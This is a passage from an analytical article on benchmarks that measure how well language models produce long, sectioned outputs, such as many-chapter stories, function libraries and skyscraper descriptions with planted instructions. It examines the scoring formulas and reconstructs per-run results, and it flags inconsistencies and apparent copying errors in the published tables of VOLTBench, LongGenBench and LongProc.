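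The same question about the denominator affects VOLTBench's structured content accuracy. He and colleagues use this measure for material that a program can test, such as Python functions and mathematical formulas:

SCA = correct sections / sections required

If the diary were a library of 40 functions and every full-length function worked, output A would score 25%, output B 27.5% and output D 45%, the same as their completion rates. Output C could legitimately score 100%, because a function that computes the area of a circle needs fewer than 20 words. With this denominator, accuracy can't exceed the completion rate on the same task, since a missing function can't be correct.

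One published table seems to break that rule. For a target of 100 sections, it lists Qwen2.5-7B with an accuracy of 99.8% and an average of 10.33 sections. The caption names two tasks, a story and a library of functions, so the section count probably comes from the story and the accuracy from the functions.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, support this explanation. Its accuracy was 3.0% for 100 functions, 1.5% for 200 and 0.6% for 500, which is what the stated formula would give if the model wrote exactly three working functions each time. But He and colleagues sometimes discuss the two columns as though they described the same output. For example, they dismiss a 99.7% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B as accuracy on only two or three sections out of 200. That reading would divide by the number of sections delivered, as STIC-1 does, which conflicts with their formula. The section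 counts and accuracies in these tables therefore can't be reliably combined into one account of what a model wrote.

### When low variation means repeated failure

All the scores so far can describe a single reply. Because sampling can give a different length each time, He and colleagues also measure how much the replies to one prompt vary. They set the number of runs, N, to five and compute the length standard deviation from the lengths L₁ to L_N and their mean μ:

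LSD = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − μ)² )

This is in words, so it tends to be larger for longer texts. Dividing it by the mean gives the length variation coefficient, which allows comparisons between short and long requests:

LVC = LSD / μ

The format standard deviation applies the first formula to the number of sections in each run, Cᵢ, with mean μ_c:

FSD = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ (Cᵢ − μ_c)² )

Suppose outputs A to D were four runs of the same prompt. Their mean length is 3,250 words, with a length standard deviation of 2,794 words and a length variation coefficient of 86%. The mean number of sections is 19.75, with a format standard deviation of 12.1. These figures correctly show that the length and section count of the next run would be unpredictable.

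If the model wrote output A every time, the length standard deviation, the length variation coefficient and the format standard deviation would all be zero, as they would be for a model that wrote the complete diary every time. The three formulas measure how much the runs differ from each other and don't include the target.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in the story task. When He and colleagues asked for 100 chapters, it wrote two in every run, so its format standard deviation was 0.00. Its replies averaged 176 words, with a length variation coefficient of 1.9%. Both measures of variation were the lowest among the nine models compared. Of these figures, only the mean length accuracy, 0.9%, shows the failure.

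A quality score would not have revealed the missing chapters either. He and colleagues had a language model grade the stories on qualities such as relevance and coherence, and told it to ignore whether they met the length requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two chapters scored 88.7%, the second-highest grade among the nine models. The researchers then left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their discussion of quality because its replies were too short to judge as long texts.

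He and colleagues call this effect "pseudo-stability" and demonstrated it on a second benchmark, HelloBench, a set of long writing tasks by Que and colleagues. They ran their unmodified base model ten times at each of two target lengths.

| Target, in words | Mean length | Standard deviation | Length variation coefficient | Mean length accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 870 | 158 | 18.2% | 43.5% |
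| 16,000 | 913 | 174 | 19.1% | 5.7% |

The coefficients in this table are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The target grew eightfold, but the replies grew by only 43 words. Their standard deviation was 174 words, which would be impressively low for texts of 16,000 words, but these texts had only about 900. A modified version of the same model averaged 16,158 words, close to the target, with a standard deviation of 1,212. Judged by standard deviation alone, the modified version would look seven times less stable than the original, even though it came much closer to the target.

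The length variation coefficient ranks those two versions correctly, at 7.5% for the modified model and 19.1% for the base model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.9% shows that such rankings are not reliable. A measure of variation is informative only alongside the mean and the target.

### Averaging before scoring

The order of the calculation also matters, because mean length accuracy averages the lengths of the runs before scoring them. Suppose a model is asked for an 8,000-word diary and returns an empty reply on one run and 16,000 words on the next. Neither reply is a usable diary, but the mean length is 8,000 words, so the mean length accuracy is 100%.

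Scoring each run before averaging gives 0% instead, because the empty reply and the double-length reply both get 0% under the same formula. The length scores of the two runs would be 0.7 and 13.5, averaging 7.1. The problem would also show in the length variation coefficient, which is 100%.

A falsely perfect average can only occur when some runs are too long, for example when repetition loops offset early stops. When every run is at or below the target, the mean length accuracy is the same in either order, as it is for outputs A to D (40.6%).

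Length deviation has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 64-word request that produces one empty reply and one of 128 words, with deviations of −100% and +100% that average to zero. This is partly why they use the length score, which can't be negative, so bad runs can't cancel each other out. When they report average deviations for exact lengths, they drop the minus signs.

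An average also depends on which runs are included. Five whole numbers can only average to a multiple of 0.2, but He and colleagues publish mean section counts of 4.33 and 40.75, so some of their averages seem to come from three or four runs instead of five. For example, three runs with 3, 4 and 6 chapters would give DeepSeek-R1's published mean of 4.33 and format standard deviation of 1.25. The reason is unclear, but if the missing runs were empty or broken, the published averages would be too favourable.

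Leaving out failed runs matters most when a test has few runs. Zhang and colleagues exclude empty replies, but these are about 0.1% of the total, or roughly 11 of the 10,800 replies from each model. In a test with five runs, four complete diaries and one empty reply give an average completion rate of 80%, which rises to 100% if the tester drops the empty reply.

Wu and colleagues use a stricter filter for their word counts, averaging length only over replies that completed at least 80% of the sections. In their shorter tasks, a LongWriter model has the highest average, at 11,036 words, although it completed only 46% of the sections overall. Because the average covers only the model's better replies, it doesn't show what length a user should expect. Applied to the four diaries, the filter would keep only output C, giving an average length of 800 words.

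## What happens when the request grows from 5 to 500 sections

In VOLTBench, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, He and colleagues measure how much a model delivers as the request grows. They raise the number of sections requested from 5 to 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Most of their results come from models of 2024 and early 2025.

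### The tasks and prompts

VOLTBench has eight tasks. Four require prose: a novel in chapters, a diary, rounds of customer service dialogue, and a description of a building floor by floor. The other four require a strict format: Python functions, mathematical formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, fictional company profiles, and fictional user profiles. Every task comes in English and Chinese, and in a simple and a complex version. A third version adds requirements to particular sections.

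The simple story prompt gives the number of chapters and a minimum length for each, and tells the model not to stop until it has written them all. The complex story prompt asks for a fantasy novel about Jeff, with plot twists, personal growth and historical background. It also asks for "around" a given number of words per chapter instead of a minimum. The two diary prompts differ in the same way.

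He and colleagues report that models wrote longer texts for simple prompts, and suggest that simple prompts leave more creative freedom. For stories and diaries, the minimum length in the wording could also explain the longer texts.

The detailed tables cover the simple English prompts, mainly those for the story and the Python functions. The story scores are consistent with a request for 200 words per chapter regardless of the number of chapters, so the total requested would rise from 1,000 words for 5 chapters to 100,000 for 500.

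### Chapters delivered in the story task

The table gives the average number of chapters each model wrote. Falcon3-Mamba-7B is an open model with a different internal design from the others.

| Chapters requested | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 41.7 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
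| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 40.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| LongWriter-8B | 3.0 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 31.8 | 16.5 |

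He et al. report that models failed in about half of the cases up to 50 sections and that every model failed above 50, but they don't say how they counted a failure. The table fits this summary if each model at each target is one case, and a case succeeds when the average reaches the target. By that rule, 18 of the 36 cases up to 50 succeed, and none of the 27 above 50 do.

For several models the drop is sudden. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all 20 chapters when the prompt asked for 20, but only three when it asked for 50. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all 50 when asked for 50, but only about 21 when asked for 100.

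GPT-4o mini is the odd case, writing 7 chapters when asked for 100 and 23 when asked for 200. The standard deviation was below two chapters at both targets, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The model may have responded differently to the two numbers. All these results come from one wording of the prompt, so it is hard to know how closely the position of any drop would match under another wording.

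The average word counts give a worse picture than the chapter counts.

| Words requested | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 590 | 1,066 | 2,068 | 5,526 | 959 | 5,594 | 3,670 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 437 | 696 | 181 | 155 | 176 | 196 | 188 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 923 | 1,220 | 1,853 | 830 | 1,198 | 1,360 | 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 562 | 827 | 1,168 | 1,895 | 1,854 | 1,530 | 1,357 |
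| Qwen2.5-7B | 495 | 745 | 915 | 1,367 | 445 | 571 | 516 |
| LongWriter-8B | 587 | 1,374 | 3,713 | 5,148 | 6,320 | 6,353 | 50,604 |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote 923 words when asked for a 5-chapter novel and 1,018 when asked for a 500-chapter one. DeepSeek-V3 reached 50 chapters by shortening them, from about 112 words each when asked for 5 chapters to 38 words each when asked for 50. At the highest target, LongWriter-8B instead wrote long chapters, averaging more than 3,000 words each, which He and colleagues describe as long but incoherent output.

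The "half" in the headline finding counts chapters regardless of their length. None of the 18 successful cases averaged the requested 200 words per chapter, so every model would have failed at every target if success had also required that length. DeepSeek-R1 came closest, with about 185 words per chapter at a target of 5 chapters.

### The runs behind the averages

An average below the target can include runs that reached it. Readers can often work out the individual results from the average and standard deviation, because many of the averages seem to cover only three or four runs instead of the stated five. For example, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.33 chapters at a target of 50, with a standard deviation of 9.43. Three runs with that average would total 130 chapters, and the only three whole numbers that also give the right standard deviation are 50, 50 and 30.

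| Model and chapters requested | Average | Standard deviation | Runs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 | 4.33 | 0.94 | 5, 5, 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 | 8.33 | 2.36 | 10, 10, 5 |
| LongWriter-8B, 20 | 15.25 | 8.23 | 20, 20, 20, 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 50 | 43.33 | 9.43 | 50, 50, 30 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B, 50 | 36.67 | 18.86 | 50, 50, 10 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B, 100 | 40.75 | 41.72 | 100, 60, 2, 1 |

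These reconstructions assume that no run went past its target. If they are right, the first five rows all count as failures in the headline finding even though most of their runs had every chapter. A single request for up to 50 chapters then had less than a 50% chance of failing, unless the runs missing from the averages were also failures. A tester who tried the prompt once with LongWriter-8B would probably have seen all 20 chapters, but could have seen just one.

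The last row is an exception to the claim that every model failed above 50. Even without the assumption about the target, at least one of the four Falcon3-Mamba runs must have had 100 chapters or more. That run can't have been a usable novel, because it had at most about 2,530 words, or 25 per chapter. This limit follows from the word counts for the same prompt, which average 1,291 with a standard deviation of 716, since no run out of four can be more than √3 standard deviations from the average.

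### Targets that exceed the output limit

Some models could not have completed the larger requests because their output limits were too low. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-4o mini* gives that model a limit of 16,384 tokens. A novel of 50 chapters at 200 words each would fit, at about 13,300 tokens, but one of 100 chapters would need about 26,700. Anthropic capped the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4,096 tokens by default, or 8,192 if the developer added a special header to the request. Google Cloud's page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives a limit of 8,000 for the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a third-party copy of DeepSeek's early documentation, gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for the final answer and a maximum of about 8,000.

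| Model | Output limit, in tokens | Chapters of 200 words that fit | Longest average story, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16,384 | 61 | 7,500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,096 or 8,192 | 15 or 30 | 930 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,000 or 8,000 | 15 or 30 | 2,500 |

These three models account for 9 of the 27 cases above 50 chapters. If He and colleagues used the companies' own APIs, all nine were impossible to complete at full length, so we can't tell from a failure whether the model would have kept going. A fairer test would leave out such targets or mark them as unreachable.

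But the limits don't explain why the replies were so short. GPT-4o mini's average reply never reached half its limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had room for at least 15 full chapters, but when the prompt asked for 20, it wrote fewer than three, or about 240 tokens. He et al. don't report stop reasons, but replies cut off at the limit would have been much longer.

They suggest that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably identify the 500-section task as too long and give a summary or an outline instead. This doesn't fit Claude's results very well, because it wrote about as much for 20 chapters as for 500, and 20 chapters would have fitted within the higher limit.

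### Why the finding does not hold for code

The Python task gives a very different result. For this task, He and colleagues report the share of required functions that work, so multiplying that share by the number required gives the average number of working functions.

| Functions requested | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 85 | 121 | 163 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
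| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 35 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 49 | 44 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 100 | 90 | 169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 92 | 199 | 141 |
| LongWriter-8B | 36 | 33 | 61 | 134 |

Llama 3.1 8B wrote about three chapters when asked for a 200-chapter novel, but 199 working functions when asked for a library of 200. Its 99.7% accuracy therefore covers an almost complete library, not just the two or three sections that He and colleagues cite in dismissing the score. Elsewhere, their appendix supports this by calling Llama's control over the number of functions in the simple English task "nearly perfect".

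Unlike the chapter counts, these scores are consistent with five runs per model. Llama's 99.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, fits four runs with all 200 functions and one with 197. Qwen2.5-7B's 99.8% at a target of 100 fits four complete libraries and one with 99 functions. GPT-4o mini's 84.6% at the same target, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points, fits four complete libraries and one in which the functions stopped working, or the output ended, after the 23rd. If so, the three models produced 12 complete libraries in 15 attempts, all at targets where every model supposedly failed.

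The result for GPT-4o mini is the most useful of the three because its average of 84.6 is easy to misread. The model probably wrote every function in four runs and fell far short in one, rather than usually leaving out about 15. Anyone planning to use such a model would need to check for rare, large failures, and reminding it to write a few more functions would help little.

He and colleagues suggest that strict formats guide the model and so make long outputs more stable. That may be true, but the tasks also differ in length. The simple code prompt sets no minimum length, and its example function has fewer than 50 words, including the comments. A hundred functions of that size come to less than 5,000 words, compared with 20,000 for a hundred chapters. Separating the effects of format and length would require comparing outputs of equal length.

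The code task is also scored less strictly than the story task. The formula counts all functions that pass a test, even if they are similar or easy to write. In the complex version, which asks for increasingly difficult functions, every model's score fell clearly once the target passed 100.

### Other tasks and a novel without chapters

Even among the prose tasks, results can differ greatly for the same target. He and colleagues publish counts for both the story and the diary at 100 sections.

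| Model | Story chapters | Diary entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 22.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 79.3 |
| LongWriter-8B | 45.0 | 46.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B wrote 79.3 diary entries but only 10.3 story chapters. He et al. attribute the first figure to the formula task and the second to code, and conclude that the logical syntax of LaTeX suits this model better than code. But the model scored 99.4% on the formulas, which would have been impossible if it had written only 79 out of 100. Its score on code at this target was 99.8%, slightly higher than on formulas.

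The diary average is consistent with runs of 100, 100 and 38 entries, at about 88 words per entry. GPT-4o mini's average is consistent with runs of 53, 7 and 7 entries. Falcon3-Mamba's spread is too wide for all four of its runs to have had 100 entries or fewer, so at least one must have had more. The counting program evidently included the extra entries, so the average of 64 doesn't show that the model typically wrote 64 of the 100 days.

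For the remaining tasks, He and colleagues mostly describe their graphs in words. Dialogue was the hardest task, and nearly every model stayed far below the target, including those that did well on other tasks. In the building task, LongWriter-8B led in Chinese, where it followed the target closely, but not in English. It did badly on user profiles, where it fell behind Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was trained from. Extra training on long texts seems to have helped with some kinds of document and hurt with others.

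Another variant asks for a single continuous novel of 20,000 words, the same length as the 100-chapter story but without chapters. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24,068 words, compared with 445 for the version with chapters, while LongWriter-8B averaged 502, compared with 6,320. The chapters may not be the only cause, because the prompt for the continuous novel comes from an earlier benchmark and is worded differently. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's 445-word average can't be due to a general inability to produce long text.

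### Requirements planted in chosen sections

The third version of the prompts tests whether a model still follows instructions late in a long text. He et al. choose about a fifth of the sections at random, from 1 section in a 5-section text to 100 in a 500-section text. Each chosen section must begin with a particular letter, contain a particular keyword and follow a particular theme.

Most models did well up to 50 sections, but LongWriter-8B failed at every length. In the other models, the number of correct sections levelled off beyond a target of 100 sections, and at 500 no model got more than 40 of the 100 planted sections right. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, got fewer sections right at 500 than at 200, although the longer text had 60 more planted sections.

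He and colleagues conclude that models can't keep track of instructions deep within a long text and drift towards the story they have already written. But their count, like Wu and colleagues' STIC-2, also drops when the model never writes a section with a planted requirement. A model that stopped after 19 of 500 chapters would reach only about four of the randomly spread requirements, so early stopping alone could produce a low score.

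To get close to 40 planted sections right, a model would have to write about 200 sections even if it made no mistakes, but no model averaged more than 20 chapters in the 500-chapter story. He and colleagues don't name the task behind these graphs. If any model came close to 40, the graphs probably show a task in which models write far more sections.

### Figures that contradict each other

He and colleagues' results for LongWriter-8B on the story task also conflict. In the appendix, they write that the model kept accurately to the targets up to 500 sections, but their table shows it writing 45 chapters out of 100 and 16.5 out of 500. The table is more believable because it agrees with the main text and the opening graph, whose caption says that all models fell far short.

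The baseline figures for the 100-section task also differ between tables. Llama 3.1 8B has a mean length accuracy of 1.7% in the main results and 48.3% in a later comparison, and Falcon3-Mamba has 6.5% and 42.1%. The later table doesn't name its task, which may not be the story. As published, its figures can't be combined with the main results.

Two sets of numbers look like copying mistakes:

- At a target of 20 chapters, the row for GLoBo, the group's own method for making output longer, has the same average number of chapters, standard deviation and length accuracy as the row for LongWriter-8B. The accuracy of 92.8% matches LongWriter's 3,713 words, but GLoBo's 4,235 words would give 94.1%. He and colleagues go on to discuss the 15.25 chapters as a serious weakness of their method, which may never have produced that result.
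- In a test without random sampling, Qwen2.5-7B averages 445 words and 10.3 sections at a target of 100. These are exactly its averages with sampling, and GLoBo's figures in the two tables match as well. The 50-section results do differ, at 14.2 sections without sampling and 43.3 with it, so they are better evidence that removing randomness doesn't prevent early stopping.

None of this changes the broad pattern in the story task, because the shortfalls at 100 chapters and above are much too large to come from a few misplaced numbers. But it does affect finer comparisons, such as which of two models stops later. He and colleagues promised to release their code and data once the paper was accepted, and the individual outputs would settle most of these questions.

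### Newer models

There do not seem to be any published VOLTBench results for the leading models of 2026. Output limits have risen since the original tests. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow 128,000 tokens in one reply, and a novel of 200 full chapters takes only about 53,000. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini stopped far below their limits, so a higher limit alone is weak evidence that newer models finish.

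*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro and others on book writing, but it scores only the first chapter. The criteria include whether the opening situation is clear and whether a mystery stays unresolved, so a model could score well without ever writing a second chapter.

There is some evidence that the problem persists in small models. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) reports that small open models still write stories that are far shorter than requested or that get much worse as they get longer, especially compared with the leading models. This suggests that the leading models now do better, but it doesn't show how many of 100 numbered chapters they would deliver.

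## Long sequences with instructions planted at known places

A model can describe all 100 floors of a building and still put the gym on the wrong floor. One version of the prompts used by He and colleagues tests for this, but Wu and colleagues built their whole benchmark around planted instructions. They presented the benchmark, LongGenBench, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They compare it to a reversed needle-in-a-haystack test, because the model has to put a fact at a set place in a long output instead of finding one in a long input.

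### A tower with a gym on floor 34

LongGenBench has four scenarios, each in a short version of about 16,000 tokens and a long version of about 32,000.

| Scenario | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | 52 weeks | 365 days |
| Restaurant menu | 52 weeks | 365 days |
| Skyscraper | 100 floors | 300 or 361 floors (Wu and colleagues give both numbers) |
| City | 10 × 10 blocks | 19 × 19 blocks |

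Every prompt contains seven planted instructions. Five are single instructions, which apply to one section each. One is a range instruction, which covers a run of neighbouring sections, and one is a periodic instruction, which recurs at a fixed interval. A program generates them from more than 20 templates of each kind and picks the floors or dates at random.

The prompt below is a shortened rewording of the skyscraper template. The planted instructions come from Wu and colleagues' examples, except those for floors 67 and 88, which were added to make up the usual five.

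> Design a skyscraper with 100 floors and follow these assignments.
>
> Single floors: a small art gallery on floor 11, an aerial gym on floor 34, a law firm on floor 54, a conference room on floor 67 and a shop on floor 88.
>
> Range: floors 1 to 9 are a shopping mall.
>
> Periodic: every 10th floor from floor 20 has a small aerial garden.
>
> Describe each floor separately in at least 150 words, and put `#*#` before each one. Write all 100 entries and leave nothing out. After the last floor, write `*** finished`.
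>
> `#*# Floor 1:`

These seven instructions produce 23 checks: five for the single floors, nine for the mall and nine for the gardens on every tenth floor from 20 to 100. The program that writes the prompt also saves this list, so the tester knows where everything belongs before the model starts writing.

### How the checker works

The checker splits the reply at the `#*#` marks and looks up the floor for each item on the list. For the gym, it gives Llama 3.1 8B the text of floor 34 and some worked examples, and asks whether the text includes an aerial gym. Llama writes a short analysis that ends with yes or no. If the model put the gym on floor 35, the answer for floor 34 is no. If the reply has no floor 34, the gym counts as a failure in STIC-2, the share of all planted instructions that the model followed. It doesn't count as a failure in STIC-1, which covers only the sections the model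 wrote.

A language model is a more reliable judge here than for a whole novel, because it reads one section and answers one narrow question. Wu and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand, and Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them on every one, so its error rate is probably below 1%. It is also one of the models being tested and therefore grades its own replies, but a question such as whether a floor has a gym gives it little opportunity to favour them.

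The completion rate detects a failure that the instruction scores don't. A model that described only the 23 of 100 floors mentioned in the prompt would score 100% on both STIC-1 and STIC-2, but its completion rate would be 23%. Wu and colleagues report that some models did respond only to the sections with planted instructions, while others stopped after the first part of the text. The completion rate drops in both cases, but the published averages don't show which happened.

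Because the instructions are placed at random, a STIC-2 score from a single prompt would mean little. A model that stopped after floor 30 of this tower would have reached 12 of the 23 checks (52%), because the mall is at the bottom. Wu and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each task, which should average out the effect of placement.

### Results at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens

The ten main models date from late 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have no results for the long version because they could write only about 16,000 tokens in one reply.

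| Model | Sections written, 16K | STIC-1 | STIC-2 | Sections written, 32K | STIC-1 | STIC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.0% | 29.0% | 27.9% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.3% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% | 23.4% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 26.5% | 18.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 60.5% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 22.0% | 17.4% | 48.2% | 37.0% | 16.3% |
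| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 24.9% | 21.1% | 63.1% | 35.8% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.0% | 27.9% | 16.1% | 40.0% | 31.7% | 12.6% |
| LongWriter-8B | 46.0% | 22.6% | 9.8% | 34.5% | 33.6% | 10.0% |
| FILM-7B | 36.0% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 37.4% | 30.9% | 10.9% |

The ability to write the sections was largely separate from the ability to follow the planted instructions. GPT-4o mini wrote nearly every section but followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, and no model followed noticeably more.

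The two instruction scores can also be used to separate wrong sections from missing ones. STIC-2 divided by STIC-1 gives the share of planted instructions whose sections the model wrote. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 22.0 / 23.4, or 94%, which is close to its completion rate. The results below are estimates because they are based on averages over many prompts.

| Model, 16K version | Instruction obeyed | Section written, instruction not obeyed | Section missing |
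|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 68% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28% | 51% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16% | 42% | 42% |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B had almost all their failures in sections they did write, so getting them to write the last few floors would hardly raise their scores. GPT-4o followed instructions better than either in the sections it wrote, but it left out many more sections. According to Wu and colleagues, it tended to provide only a few example sections instead of the full text.

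STIC-1 is higher on the long version than on the short one for all eight models with both scores. For Mistral 7B, it rises from 22% to 37%. The increase probably comes from early stopping rather than from better instruction following in longer texts. Most of these models wrote a smaller share of the long version, and a model that stops early is graded only on the beginning, where instructions are easiest to follow. Phi-3.5, an extra model in the results, has the highest STIC-1, at 62.9%, but wrote only 7.4% of the sections.

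The sections were also shorter than the prompts required. A hundred floors at 150 words each come to 15,000 words, or about 20,000 tokens, which is more than GPT-4o mini could write in one reply. It reached 97% by writing less on each floor. Its nearly complete replies averaged 8,940 words, but the four short prompts require an average of about 12,700. In the long version, 32,000 tokens leave room for only about 66 words per day of the diary.

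### Where in the text the instructions fail

Wu and colleagues also plotted how well models followed the instructions at each point in the text. Models did well at the start, but their performance began to decline after about 4,000 tokens and got worse towards 16,000. If each section has the minimum length, 4,000 tokens is around week 15 of the diary or floor 20 of the tower. It is unclear whether sections that a model never wrote count as failures in these curves. If they do, early stopping alone would lower the curves.

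Models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on ranges and much worse on periodic instructions, such as an event every four weeks from week 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra reasoning that recurring events require. Position may also contribute, because periodic instructions continue to the end of the text, where sections are most often missing.

The paper prints two outputs as examples of typical errors. In the first, a photographer named Noah keeps a weekly diary. He goes to a fitness retreat in Bali in weeks 6 and 7, as the prompt requires. The prompt also requires him to run with a local club every five weeks from week 10, but the printed passages for weeks 15, 35 and 45 are about his family and the weather.

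The second output describes a tower and correctly places an art gallery on floor 11. Floors 32 to 39 should be a company's headquarters, but floor 34 has a small cinema. Floors 60 and 90 should have sky gardens but instead have a watchmaker's workshop and a digital marketing centre. Wu and colleagues also mark floor 32 as wrong, which is debatable because it combines corporate offices with a photography studio. The sections for all these floors are correctly numbered, so they count as delivered.

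Some problems don't affect the scores, because the checker looks only for the planted details. About 45% of the long outputs repeated themselves significantly, and a setting that penalises repetition helped little. Diaries set in San Francisco recorded warm weather even in December.

### What one run per prompt leaves unseen

Wu and colleagues ran each prompt once, with greedy decoding. Their 100 prompts per task measure a model's average performance across different towers, but not how much its replies to the same tower would vary with sampling. They describe Qwen2-7B as stopping at roughly 60 floors, but because they don't publish the spread across prompts, its 60% could also mean that 60 replies in 100 were complete and the rest almost empty.

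A small experiment suggests that the results depend on the prompt's wording. For three models, Wu and colleagues changed the order of the planted instructions and had GPT-4 rewrite the main request. Mistral 7B's completion rate fell from 81.8% to 62.3%, LongWriter-8B's from 46.0% to 24.3% and Qwen2-7B's from 60.0% to 57.3%. The ranking stayed the same, so the benchmark may still be useful for comparing models, but a completion rate measured with one wording is a poor guide to the rate with another.

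The rates also leave out most refusals, because Wu and colleagues included a prepared opening for the answer in every prompt to stop models from refusing or going off topic.

### Table rows and procedure steps

LongGenBench checks only a few facts because a floor can be described in many ways. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tasks in which each step has one correct result. In one task, the model receives the source code of a web page, such as a list of films, and has to copy the title, year, genre and rating of each film into a table. In another, it follows a route through a list of cities, each with one onward connection, and writes down every step. The other four tasks are translating pseudocode into C++, tracking where characters in a story believe objects are, solving a number puzzle and planning a trip. Each task comes in up to three sizes, with outputs of roughly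 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens.

Ye and colleagues tested 23 models, mostly from 2024. The scores below are averages over the tasks.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 57.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |

None of the scores counts missing items separately from wrong ones. The table task uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the written rows that are correct) and recall (the share of the required rows that the model got right):

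F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the page lists 100 films and a model writes the first 50 rows correctly and then stops, its precision is 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 67%. A model that writes all 100 rows and gets 33 of them wrong also has an F1 of 67%. In the route task, the whole output has to match exactly, so a single missing or wrong city brings the score to zero. For the number puzzle and the trip, only the final solution counts, so a model could skip steps without lowering its score.

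Ye and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors in the largest table tasks. Eight came from skipping rows in the middle or writing only the first few, and seven came from invented details, such as a wrong street name in an address. These tables needed only about 3,700 tokens on average, far below GPT-4o's output limit. Skipping therefore also happens when the model only has to copy rows from its input.

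Their test isolates the effect of position better than the curves in LongGenBench do. They divided the correct output into four quarters, gave the model the correct text up to the start of one quarter and had it continue from there. Models still did worse in the later quarters of the route and belief tasks. Mistakes in earlier quarters can't explain this, because the model was given the correct text for those quarters.

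Ye and colleagues also report how often some models finished within their token budget, which separates unfinished answers from wrong ones. In the largest trip-planning tasks, Qwen2.5-32B finished 82% of its replies, but 6% of the finished replies were correct. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model based on it, finished 36% within 16,000 tokens, and 61% of those were correct. The reasoning model failed mainly because it ran out of tokens, while ordinary models typically stopped early even when given more.

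### Paired constraints and checks

LongWeave, the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, uses tasks closer to office work. Its scripts create the check first and then build the task around it. For a biography, a script generates a network of facts about a fictional person. It gives the model each fact in a bare form, called the constraint, and keeps a matching sentence, called the verifier, to check whether the finished text contains the fact. Other tasks include writing a sales report from a table of transactions, writing a news article in Associated Press style and repairing Python code. In the task most like the example of the gym on floor 34, the model writes a long dictionary with one given entry at a given position.

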